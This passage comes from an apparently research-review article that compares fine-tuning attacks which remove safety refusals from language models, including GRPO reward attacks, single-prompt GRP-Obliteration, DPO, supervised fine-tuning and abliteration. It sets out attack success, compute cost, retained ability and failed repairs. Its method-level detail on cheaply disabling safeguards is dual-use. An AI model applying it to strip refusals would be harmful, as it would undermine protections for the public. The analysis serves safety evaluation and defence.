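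The explanation fits the earlier worked example, in which the loss on a reversed pair fell almost to zero while the refusal was still far more likely than the harmful answer. Unfamiliar text alone cannot explain the failure, because supervised fine-tuning on the same answers worked well. The cause is more likely how DPO handles a pair of very different answers. Checking this would require pairs whose answers are more alike, and the researchers report no such test.

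One DPO setup is also weak evidence about DPO in general, because the outcome can depend on $\beta$, the length of training and the source of the answers. The paper describes careful tuning of the supervised baseline but gives no settings for DPO. The length of training made a large difference in one series of supervised runs on Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate was 9.4% when training stopped too early, 81.0% at the best stopping point and about 66% when training went on too long. A researcher who tried only the shortest run might have concluded that supervised fine-tuning hardly works.

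Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, reached 70.20% on GPT-4.1 with only ten preference pairs of a different kind, and even one pair had an effect on open models. Their model, test and judge were different, so this doesn't contradict the 42.41%, but it does show that DPO can weaken refusals with little data. The HarmRLVR comparison shows only that DPO did much worse than the other two methods with its 64 pairs and training setup.

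### GRP-Obliteration's single prompt

In February 2026, Russinovich and colleagues reduced the number of prompts to one. They attacked 15 open models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters each, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. One version used a set of prompts from AdvBench, and the other used a single request for disinformation. Microsoft describes that request as relatively mild because it does not mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content.

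To compare attacks, the researchers multiplied the attack success rate by retained utility, which is the attacked model's performance on ordinary tasks divided by the original model's:

$$\text{combined score}=\text{ASR}\times\frac{U_{\text{attacked}}}{U_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $U$ is performance on an ordinary benchmark. The researchers used five safety benchmarks and six ordinary ones. The product penalizes attacks that damage the model, but attacks that produce different kinds of model can get the same score. An attack with a 90% success rate that retains 90% of the model's utility scores 81%, and so does an attack with an 81% success rate and no loss of utility.

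| Attack | Mean combined score | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the full prompt set | 81% | 15 |
| GRPO with one prompt | 79% | 15 |
| Abliteration | 69% | 15 |
| TwinBreak | 58% | 10 |

Using a single prompt therefore lowered the score by only two points on average. In a separate test on three models, Russinovich and colleagues repeatedly halved the training set until one prompt was left, retraining the models each time. The attack remained effective at every size.

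One prompt may be enough to make a model willing to help, but the extra prompts may still have made the answers more useful. Averaged over the 15 models, the full-set and single-prompt versions scored within two points of each other on four of the five safety benchmarks. On the fifth, StrongREJECT, which also measures how useful an answer is, the full set scored 64% and the single prompt 59%. This difference is small and varies between models, so the benefit of the extra prompts is uncertain.

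Training on "one prompt" also involved much more than the prompt itself. The researchers copied the prompt across several machines, each of which generated its own answers, and a run typically lasted between one and ten passes. The model therefore learned from many different answers to the same request. Although the prompt had no label, GPT-4.1 judged every answer in detail, using a long set of instructions with worked scoring examples.

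### What the GRP-Obliteration baselines can show

Abliteration finds and removes a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusal. TwinBreak compares the activations caused by similar harmful and harmless prompts, then deletes the parameters that seem responsible for safety. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, neither attack trains the model to imitate harmful answers.

Russinovich and colleagues did not include a supervised baseline, so their results cannot show whether one prompt with a grader works better than one prompt with a written answer, or than the 10 written examples in the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They do show that reinforcement learning can work with fewer prompts than the two editing methods, which need sets of harmful and harmless prompts.

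The average combined scores also overstate reinforcement learning's advantage over abliteration. For abliteration, the researchers used modified models that other people had published, and some of these were badly damaged. One 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 84.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before abliteration and 1.7% afterwards. Low scores on the four Ministral models pulled down abliteration's average. Without them, abliteration and the single-prompt attack both have a combined score of roughly 80% in the published results.

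TwinBreak's 58% comes from only 10 models, because its public code did not support the Ministral models or GPT-OSS. Its results also varied widely. It reduced Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 87.6% to 3.6%, but on several other models it had high attack success with moderate losses. GRP-Obliteration's more defensible advantage is consistency, since it worked on all 15 models and damaged none of them as severely as the baselines damaged some of theirs.

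The GRPO attack needs fewer prompts than abliteration but probably takes much more computing, although the researchers did not compare running times. Abliteration uses the model's activations on a set of prompts to change its weights, while GRPO repeatedly generates answers, scores them and trains the model.

### Fewer prompts, more computing

The HarmRLVR results allow a rough comparison of how much training each attack needs for similar success. On Llama-3-8B, the reinforcement learning run reached a 79.7% attack success rate after 20 passes, or 5,120 rollouts. Supervised fine-tuning reached 84.3% after processing 1,600 answers. A more aggressive reinforcement learning run reached 97.5% in 20 passes, but with further training the model collapsed and the rate fell to zero.

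A rollout also takes more computing than a written answer of the same length. By a common rule of thumb, running a token through a model costs one unit of arithmetic and calculating the weight update costs another two. Training on a written answer then costs three units per token. A rollout costs about five: one to generate it, one for a grader of similar size to read it and three to train on it. For the full runs on Llama-3-8B, this gives

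$$\frac{25{,}600\times5}{1{,}600\times3}\approx27$$

so reinforcement learning took about 27 times as much arithmetic. The true ratio may be higher, because the grader in HarmRLVR also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. Generation is slow for another reason as well. A model has to produce a rollout one token at a time, whereas it can process all the tokens of a written answer together.

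When Liu and colleagues kept up supervised training on the same 64 written answers, the attack's success eventually fell because the model overfitted, meaning that it learned those particular answers too closely. Reinforcement learning kept improving for longer because each pass produced new rollouts. An attacker with few prompts and plenty of computing time can therefore get further with reinforcement learning. A supervised attacker would probably need more written answers to make good use of the same computing time.

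Both attacks need little compute. The 100-pass HarmRLVR run took about 1.5 hours on four H200 graphics processors (GPUs), or six GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues used 4,000 prompts, over 60 times as many, but their reinforcement learning runs took only 1.33 to 1.83 GPU-hours on the same type of processor. They trained for fewer rollouts and used a small, fast grader.

Methods that use fewer resources per update may not use fewer in total. Liu and colleagues also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Reinforcement learning with LoRA still reached 95.07% on average but needed 500 passes instead of 100 or 200. Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA reached only 64.26% after 200 passes.

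Attacks can also be measured by their cost. Huang and colleagues report that harmful reinforcement learning through a hosted service can cost as little as $20, while the ten-example supervised attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost under $0.20 in 2023. The models and prices differ too much for a fair comparison, but most attackers could afford either attack.

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning attacks need few prompts. Ten prompts did better than 64 written examples on Llama-3-8B, and one prompt was enough to weaken refusals in 15 models. Reinforcement learning also needs no written answers, but the attacker must have a suitable grader.

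It is less clear whether reinforcement learning uses computing efficiently. In HarmRLVR, supervised fine-tuning reached a success rate above 80% with far less work, but reinforcement learning achieved a higher final rate. When Feng and colleagues gave the two attacks similar computing time and thousands of prompts, reinforcement learning produced the more harmful models, but they did not measure how much computing each method needed to reach the same success rate.

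## What the attacked model can still do

An attack success rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, but not whether the model can still reason or whether its help would work. An attacker gains little from removing a model's refusals if doing so ruins the model, so researchers also test what the model can still do after an attack.

### Willingness, retained ability and harmful ability

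Willingness is the share of harmful requests that a model tries to answer. Retained general ability is how well it performs ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, compared with before the attack. Harmful ability is how well it performs dangerous tasks when it tries.

Harmful ability is the hardest of these to measure, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero on a test of dangerous knowledge. If a model attempts a share $w$ of the questions and gets a share $k$ of its attempts right, its score is

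$$S=w\times k$$

Suppose a model would be right 65% of the time but attempts only 23% of the questions, so it scores 15%. An attack that makes it attempt every question raises the score to 65% without teaching it any new facts. An attacker benefits whether an attack adds dangerous knowledge or only gets the model to share what it already knew, but the difference matters to a developer.

### A comparison with similar computing time

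Feng and colleagues measured all of this in one study. They attacked Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and with supervised fine-tuning at a low, a middle and a high learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Both attacks ran on the same two graphics processors, and the supervised runs took 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours, about as long as the reinforcement learning runs. Both also used data from BeaverTails, with 15,000 question-and-answer pairs for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

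The researchers used a classifier to identify unsafe answers to harmful requests. They tested general ability on 500 school math problems from GSM8K, 500 competition problems from MATH, and MMLU-pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

Feng and colleagues built a test of harmful ability called WMDP-evil. It is based on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Many of those questions read like ordinary technical ones, so a safety-trained model has no reason to refuse them. Feng and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question with an openly malicious purpose without changing the correct answer, then discarded any rewritten questions that a moderation tool did not flag.

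| Model | Attack | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 9.3% | 81.0% | 65.4% | 44.9% | 16.5% |
| | Supervised, low rate | 32.9% | 74.8% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| | Supervised, middle rate | 65.2% | 36.4% | 45.8% | 38.0% | 42.3% |
| | Supervised, high rate | 64.5% | 40.0% | 41.2% | 37.4% | 36.2% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 78.8% | 63.6% | 44.3% | 50.0% |
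| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 57.2% | 15.0% |
| | Supervised, low rate | 30.0% | 87.6% | 70.8% | 57.1% | 30.4% |
| | Supervised, middle rate | 65.5% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| | Supervised, high rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 45.8% | 11.8% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 57.1% | 65.3% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 20.1% | 73.0% | 52.0% | 42.6% | 14.6% |
| | Supervised, low rate | 69.0% | 74.2% | 49.2% | 38.6% | 29.8% |
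| | Supervised, middle rate | 64.9% | 70.4% | 41.4% | 35.8% | 24.2% |
| | Supervised, high rate | 70.9% | 43.2% | 25.6% | 38.0% | 25.2% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 75.0% | 52.6% | 41.4% | 50.1% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, middle-rate supervised training cut GSM8K accuracy from 89.4% to 33.2%, while reinforcement learning left it at 89.2%. The model attacked with reinforcement learning also gave more harmful answers and scored higher on WMDP-evil.

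Random guessing among four options would score about 25% on WMDP-evil, but the original models scored about 15%, so they must have been refusing many questions. The rise from 15.0% to 65.3% on Qwen2.5-7B is therefore at least partly a rise in willingness to answer, and the earlier arithmetic shows that willingness could account for all of it. The attack rewarded harmfulness and its training data contained no answers, so the model probably learned little new biology or chemistry. Testing the original models on neutral versions of the same questions would show how much they already knew, but the published comparison does not include those scores.

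The test does show that a model can be willing to answer harmful requests and still score poorly. After high-rate supervised training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 68.1% of the StrongREJECT requests but scored 11.8% on WMDP-evil, less than it had before the attack. All three supervised versions of Ministral-8B scored near chance. These models had either lost the relevant knowledge or become bad at picking an option when asked to, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

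### Whether reinforcement learning dominates

Feng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning achieves a better combination of attack strength and retained ability than supervised training can. That conclusion holds only if reinforcement learning makes models more willing to help while preserving at least as much ability, and if the supervised runs are close to the best a supervised attacker could manage. If the claim is about the method itself, the difference must also come from how the model is trained, not from the particular answers it imitated.

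There is good evidence on how willing the attacked models are to give harmful answers. Reinforcement learning produced the largest share of harmful answers on both test sets for all three models. The smallest lead was on HarmBench, where Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 45% of the time after reinforcement learning and 44% after high-rate supervised training, a difference of four answers out of 400. A second judge rated answers from 0 to 10, with 0 for anything incoherent or unrealistic and higher scores for useful detail. On the same HarmBench requests, the reinforcement learning version averaged 9.0 and the best supervised version 7.5. Neither judge checked whether the details were correct. In some extreme cases of reward hacking, the reward model gave high scores to answers that people considered harmless, so the researchers used different models for the evaluation.

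The evidence that reinforcement learning preserves ability better than supervised training is good for supervised runs at the middle and high learning rates, but weaker for those at the low one. Across nine comparisons on ordinary tests, a supervised run beat reinforcement learning only once, by three MATH problems out of 500. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the low-rate supervised run trailed by only 1.6 points on both GSM8K and MATH and tied on MMLU-pro. With 500 problems, chance can easily produce gaps of that size. Low-rate supervised training kept nearly all of that model's ability, but it was a weaker attack, producing harmful answers to only 30.0% of the StrongREJECT requests, against 78.6% for reinforcement learning.

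Feng and colleagues describe a strict trade-off for supervised attackers, in which a higher rate makes the attack stronger but the model weaker. Ministral-8B does not fit this well. The low-rate attack worked almost as well as the high-rate one (69.0% against 70.9%) and preserved the model's GSM8K score, while the high-rate attack lowered that score by 31 points. Reinforcement learning was still the stronger attack on that model, by about 15 points.

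I'd expect the weakest point to be the choice of supervised runs.

On Qwen2.5-7B, going from the lowest of the three learning rates to the middle one raised harmful answers from 30.0% to 65.5% and cut GSM8K accuracy from 87.6% to 33.2%. The researchers did not try a rate in between, which might have produced most of the increase in harmful answers with only a small loss of GSM8K accuracy.

Matching the computing time also affected the comparison, because the supervised runs went through 15,000 written answers twice to fill the same time. The 2023 attacks had needed 100 or fewer, so a shorter supervised run might have removed the refusals with less damage.

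Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA. At the same learning rate, supervised training with LoRA left GSM8K accuracy at 49.6%, compared with 33.2% with full training, but the attack was slightly weaker. Reinforcement learning with LoRA kept accuracy at 87.8%, but the WMDP-evil score was 55.0%, ten points lower than with full training. Reinforcement learning therefore kept its advantage over supervised training when both used LoRA, though this comparison covers only one model and one dataset.

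### What the supervised models lost

Before the attack, Qwen2.5-7B did better on the school problems in GSM8K than on harder competition problems. After middle-rate supervised training, it solved 33.2% of the school problems and 61.0% of the competition problems. A model that had forgotten arithmetic could not have solved that many competition problems, so the training more likely changed how the model wrote its answers to short questions, for example by making it skip the working.

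The HarmRLVR results follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy across three tests: GSM8K, SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) and AG News (sorting news stories by topic).

| Model | Before the attack | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.28% | 66.13% | 80.93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.00% | 67.43% | 75.32% |
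| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.93% | 87.73% | 88.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.33% | 82.83% | 82.73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.47% | 88.53% | 88.93% |

Most of Llama-3-8B's drop in performance after supervised training came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 81.3% to 51.6%. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell only from 29.4% to 28.4%, and the model's rating in open-ended conversation only from 7.48 to 7.44 out of 10. Liu and colleagues describe the results as significant degradation in reasoning, but the MATH result suggests that much of the model's reasoning ability survived.

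Supervised training caused a large drop in accuracy on only two of the five models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 5.7 points. Both attacks raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by more than eight points. Training on harmful requests is unlikely to have made it better at mathematics or at reading film reviews, so the average must partly reflect how a model presents its answers. The average is also sensitive to minor settings. Changing one in the reinforcement learning run on Llama-3-8B raised its accuracy from 80.9% to 86.9%, a larger change than most in the table.

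The quality of the written answers may explain some of the losses, since training on weak or terse answers could make a model weak or terse. The two studies allow a rough check, because both trained Qwen2.5-7B at the same learning rate. In Feng and colleagues' study, the model lost 56 points on GSM8K. In Liu and colleagues' study, its average over GSM8K and two other tests fell by 0.2 points, and it must still have solved at least 63% of the GSM8K problems, even if it scored perfectly on the other two tests. The learning rate alone cannot explain that difference.

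Liu and colleagues trained on 64 answers from an uncensored model, while Feng and colleagues trained on 15,000 from a public dataset. Either the source or the number of answers could explain the different results, and neither study varied one while holding the other fixed. The same 64 answers lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 12 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by almost nothing, even though the Qwen model trained on them for longer, so answer quality can't be the whole explanation.

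### Why learning from rollouts may cause less forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare how much forgetting supervised training and reinforcement learning cause, nearly always on harmless tasks.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and supervised training to teach Qwen2.5-3B mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on older tests. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left the older scores nearly unchanged, while supervised training lowered them.

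Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the starting model. Suppose the reward $R(y)$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for any other. Many distributions over answers earn full reward, and the one nearest to the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$q^*=\arg\min_{q}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)]=1$$

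The solution drops every answer that scores 0 and scales up the rest by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. If the rewarded answers had a total probability of $P$ at the start, the divergence is $-\log P$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with such a reward converges to the nearest solution that the model can represent.

A model might refuse a request 90% of the time and otherwise give one of three harmful answers, with probabilities of 8%, 1.9% and 0.1%. The nearest fully compliant model gives them 80%, 19% and 1% of the time, at a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.3. A supervised attacker who happens to supply the rarest answer pulls the model toward giving it every time, at a divergence of −log 0.001, or 6.9. This divergence is larger because the original model was less likely to write that answer, which may be no worse than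 the others.

In their experiments, divergence from the starting model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. A model trained with supervision on text from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off, which suggests that the text matters more than the algorithm. A similar experiment with harmful answers would show how much of the loss of ability under supervised training comes from unfamiliar text, but neither attack study reports one.

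The same study also tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it punishes bad answers, which supervised training does not do. Models trained with a version of reinforcement learning that only rewarded correct answers forgot as little as those trained with GRPO. Models trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, forgot about as much as those given supervised training. If that holds for harmful data, preference reversal should reduce a model's abilities about as much as harmful supervised fine-tuning does, since both use answers fixed in advance.

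Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty left the trade-off about the same in most cases, so the penalty does not seem to be what protects old abilities. In Liu and colleagues' attack on Llama-3-8B, accuracy was also similar without the penalty (80.9%) and with it (about 80%). Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that supervised training on correct answers written by the starting model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but that collecting fresh answers from the model at the start of each pass helped a great deal.

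The attacked models also fit the theory. Liu and colleagues measured a divergence on ordinary prompts of 0.13 after supervised training and 0.02 after reinforcement learning. On harmful prompts, the figures were 0.18 and 0.03. If these figures are averages per token, a model could stop refusing and still show a small divergence, because a large change in the first few words would be averaged with almost no change afterwards. Safety training seems to have most of its effect on those first few words.

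Chen and colleagues count refusing harmful requests among the abilities a model should keep, so their finding implies that harmless reinforcement learning preserves refusals better than harmless supervised training does. An attacker wants to remove refusals and keep the model's other abilities. Harmful reinforcement learning can do this because its reward targets refusals, but results on harmless tasks do not guarantee that the other abilities will survive.

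*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens in the training text that contradict a confident prediction by the model. Such tokens are common in written answers but rare in a model's own rollouts, and ignoring them during training nearly eliminated forgetting. A harmful demonstration has some of these tokens at its opening, where a safety-trained model confidently expects a refusal. A supervised attack cannot avoid that conflict, though it could avoid conflicts caused by style. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the internal circuits of Qwen2.5-3B before and after training on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits, but the model learned the task more slowly.

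### How much careful tuning changes

Not everyone accepts that learning from rollouts is the cause. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that divergence correlated positively with forgetting on one dataset but often negatively on a second. This casts doubt on the explanation but doesn't refute it, because there were only six data points for each model and task.

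Joshi, Srebro and Malach made the stronger challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026). They argue that earlier studies tuned supervised training badly, because researchers who choose settings only for performance on the new task tend to pick aggressive ones that do needless damage. In one test on tool use, a gentler supervised run scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but kept 9.3 points more on older ones. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues found that supervised training caused the most forgetting, and found settings that matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

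Supervised training sometimes did worse than a method that learns from the model's own answers. On US bar exam questions, the best supervised run gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on older tests, while the other method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The other method also worked across a wider range of settings, which is a practical advantage even where the best results are equal.

Liu and colleagues stopped each run when the model was most harmful, without considering what else it had lost. Joshi and colleagues warn against this kind of selection. Reinforcement learning can also reduce accuracy when it is tuned badly. At a higher learning rate, Liu and colleagues' attack on Llama-3-8B still succeeded 97.3% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54.9%, compared with 66.1% after supervised training.

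Joshi and colleagues also found that most forgetting appeared in tests where the model must write out an answer, such as mathematics and code, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern under Feng and colleagues' middle-rate attack, losing 56 points on GSM8K and fewer than 8 on MMLU-pro. This is further evidence that the attack disrupted the model's way of answering more than its knowledge.

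Based on these studies, reinforcement learning probably preserves a model's ability more easily than supervised training does, especially when the attacker does not tune carefully. The studies do not show that a well-tuned supervised attack must do worse, because nobody in either attack study looked for supervised settings that made the model harmful while preserving its ability.

### Testing an open model before release

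*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures how much an open-weight model's effective dangerous capabilities increase when its safeguards are removed. In Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, this gap widened as the models got larger, so results from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters may understate what an attacker could get from a larger one. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning sometimes lowered the quality of the answers, but removing them by abliteration did not.

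In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss before its release. To estimate the worst harm that a skilled and well-funded attacker could do with the model in biology and cybersecurity, they fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in both. They compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

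Overall, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was less capable than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might add slightly to the biological capabilities the public already had from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss. They acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at worst, so gpt-oss may have added even less than it appeared to. If releases are decided by comparison with existing models, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, while the total risk keeps growing. The comparison with o3 partly guards against this, since it ties the result to a fixed risk level as well as to other models.

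## How far the change spreads and whether it can be undone

An attack might teach a model to answer only one kind of harmful request, such as requests for disinformation, or it might stop the model from refusing harmful requests in general. It might also make the model broadly misaligned, meaning that it shows malicious intent or recommends illegal or unethical acts even when the user asks an innocent question. An attack success rate can't detect broad misalignment, because it is measured only on harmful requests.

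A model can be trained never to refuse requests without becoming broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. They asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a second model graded the answers for malice. The helpful-only model scored 7% for misalignment, and its failures were limited to a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

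### From one prompt to 44 categories

After GRP-Obliteration training on a single disinformation prompt, gpt-oss-20b also stopped refusing most other kinds of harmful requests. Russinovich and colleagues tested the model on Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful or questionable requests. The attack success rate rose from 13% to 93%. It was at least 60% in every category, including 25 in which the original model had given no harmful answers. Each category has only about ten requests, so the individual rates are rough, but chance could not explain an increase across so many categories.

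Training must have weakened something that refusals in many categories share, as Russinovich and colleagues also suggest, because a disinformation prompt cannot have taught the model how to answer requests about malware or violence.

This was the largest increase among the 15 models tested. The attack brought the other 14 to between 76% and 98%, but six of those started above 50%, so they had less room to rise. Sorry-Bench also includes fairly mild categories, such as medical and financial advice. On StrongREJECT, which also scores usefulness, gpt-oss-20b reached only 46% after the single-prompt attack and 61% after training on the full prompt set. The model's willingness to answer therefore spread further than its ability to answer usefully.

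A model's original strengths in particular categories may not matter much after an attack. Zhang and colleagues compared four models whose safeguards differed by category and found that they gave unsafe answers in similar patterns after the attack. They attribute those patterns to the training data.

### Asking the attacked model to rate harm

Russinovich and colleagues used two probes to investigate why one prompt has such a wide effect. In the first, they asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 Sorry-Bench requests from 0 to 9, before and after the single-prompt attack. They calculated an expected rating from the probability $p(i)$ that the model gave to each digit $i$:

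$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rating}]=\sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p(i)$$

A model that assigns a 70% probability to a rating of 8 and a 30% probability to a rating of 6 has an expected rating of 7.4. The mean expected rating over the 100 requests fell from 7.97 to 5.96. The expected rating dropped for 93% of the requests and rose for 3%.

This result shows that the attack changed more than the opening words of a refusal, since the model only had to give a digit and the training had not involved ratings. It does not show that the model had stopped recognizing harm. A model trained to comply might rate everything lower, and the researchers did not ask it to rate harmless requests, which would have tested this. The new mean is also well above the scale's midpoint of 4.5. The attacked model answered 76% of Sorry-Bench requests harmfully, so it probably complied with many requests that it still rated as fairly harmful.

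### Directions tied to refusal

In the second probe, Russinovich and colleagues compared Gemma2-9B's internal activations for 62 harmful and 100 harmless prompts at one layer. They extracted the four directions that best captured the difference, in both the original model and the attacked one. The average angle between the two sets of directions was 29.2°, where 0° would mean identical sets and 90° perpendicular ones.

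They then altered these directions while the original model answered 42 harmful requests:

| Change to the original model's activations | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove the original model's directions | 28.6% |
| Remove the attacked model's directions | 61.9% |
| Remove the original directions and add the attacked model's | 47.6% |

The drop to 28.6% is good evidence that the original directions help cause refusals in the original model. The attacked model's directions overlap with them but have a weaker effect. None of these tests changed the attacked model's activations, so they do not show why that model complies. A more direct test would be to restore the original directions in the attacked model and check whether its refusals return.

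The 29° angle is harder to interpret. Two random sets of four directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so much of the original structure remains. The researchers also don't report the angle for a model fine-tuned on harmless data, so some of the rotation may come from fine-tuning in general.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured the angle between a reward model's activations for sound and harmful advice. Training the model to prefer harmful advice reduced the angle from 27.6° to 3.5°, but training it to prefer polite answers, with no harmful advice in the data, also reduced it to about 4°. Nearly all of the change came from narrow fine-tuning itself, and only a further rotation of one or two degrees was specific to harmful data.

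### Weaker spread in image models

Russinovich and colleagues also attacked a safety-trained version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used 200 prompts about sexual content and rewarded images that a classifier rated as harmful. On new sexual prompts, the share of harmful images rose from 56% to nearly 90%. The increases for violent and disturbing images, which the training prompts did not cover, were smaller and less consistent.

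The researchers suggest that a language model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, so removing its refusals exposes knowledge it already has. An image model may have seen too few examples of some harmful content to generate it, and safety training may have suppressed some of what it did learn. If so, removing its general tendency to refuse would not be enough to make it produce that content.

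Missing knowledge is a plausible but untested explanation for why the attack fails to spread. Researchers could test it by measuring how well the model draws violent scenes before its safety training. If the model draws them well and the attack still fails to spread, missing knowledge cannot be the reason.

### Changes in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, and a safety-trained one often uses this text to consider whether it should help. Liu and colleagues found that after harmful reinforcement learning, the models used it to plan a relevant answer to the harmful request and no longer weighed the ethics of giving one. After harmful supervised fine-tuning, the models left the reasoning empty, perhaps because the training answers contained none.

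The evidence for these changes consists of examples, with no measurement of how often they occurred. The grader for Qwen3-8B scored the model's reasoning as well as its final answers, so the attack directly rewarded the change. The grader for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored only the final answers, so any loss of ethical reasoning in that model would be a side effect.

Liu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning still gives some protection after the attack. With four rollouts per prompt and only the final answer scored, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B was 69.7% when the model wrote out its reasoning and 91.5% when it did not. Scoring the reasoning as well raised the rate with reasoning to 84.0%, still below the rate without it.

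### The failed repair

Liu and colleagues tried to undo the damage by training the attacked Llama-3-8B on the same 64 prompts with the reward reversed. The attack success rate fell only from 96.86% to 96.48%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 80.93% to 52.90%, and the model's rating in open-ended conversation fell from 7.73 to 2.73 out of 10.

The published figures for the repaired model are inconsistent. Its average harm rating is given as 4.67 out of 5, but if 96.48% of the answers received a 5, the average would be at least 4.86. If the average was 4.67, the attack success rate (the share of answers rated 5) was at most about 92%. The repair failed either way, but its exact effect is uncertain.

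The same reversed reward had nearly eliminated harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had not been attacked. Liu and colleagues infer that a few prompts can destroy safety training but cannot restore it.

A simpler explanation is that the attacked model produced almost no refusals for the grader to reward. After the attack, only 3.14% of its test answers fell short of the top harm rating, and the average rating was 4.96. These figures imply that the model refused at most about 0.5% of the requests. At that rate, 2% of groups of four rollouts would contain a refusal, or about one of the 64 groups in each pass. The DeepSeek model gave top-rated harmful answers only 29% of the time, so more than 99% of its groups of four would have contained a less harmful answer to reward.

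However, the attack succeeded despite a similar shortage. Before it, Llama-3-8B gave fully harmful answers 1.79% of the time, so about 7% of groups of four contained at least one. The attack therefore started with few useful groups, though at least three times as many as the repair. A shortage of refusals would make a repair slow, but not necessarily impossible.

It also doesn't explain why the model got so much worse at ordinary tasks. If the scores had taught the model nothing, its abilities should have stayed about the same. GRPO may have caused the decline by magnifying small score differences. When all four answers are harmful, those differences may have nothing to do with refusing, and many large updates based on them could damage a model without making it safer.

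Researchers could test these explanations by stopping the attack early and then reversing the reward. After 20 passes, the attacked Llama-3-8B still gave many answers that were less harmful. If the reversed reward worked from that point, a shortage of refusals would be the better explanation. Researchers could also train the fully attacked model on a few written refusals before reversing the reward. Without such tests, one failed attempt to repair one model is too little evidence of a fundamental asymmetry.

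### Repair with written refusals

Supervised training can restore lost refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied models that had lost refusals through fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

The researchers also restored some refusals without training, by making each answer begin with an apology. This lowered the attack success rate from 85.70% to 34.85% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.60% to 2.12% in another, so the models still had some ability to refuse. But the damage was accidental, and a model trained with harmful rewards might be harder to repair.

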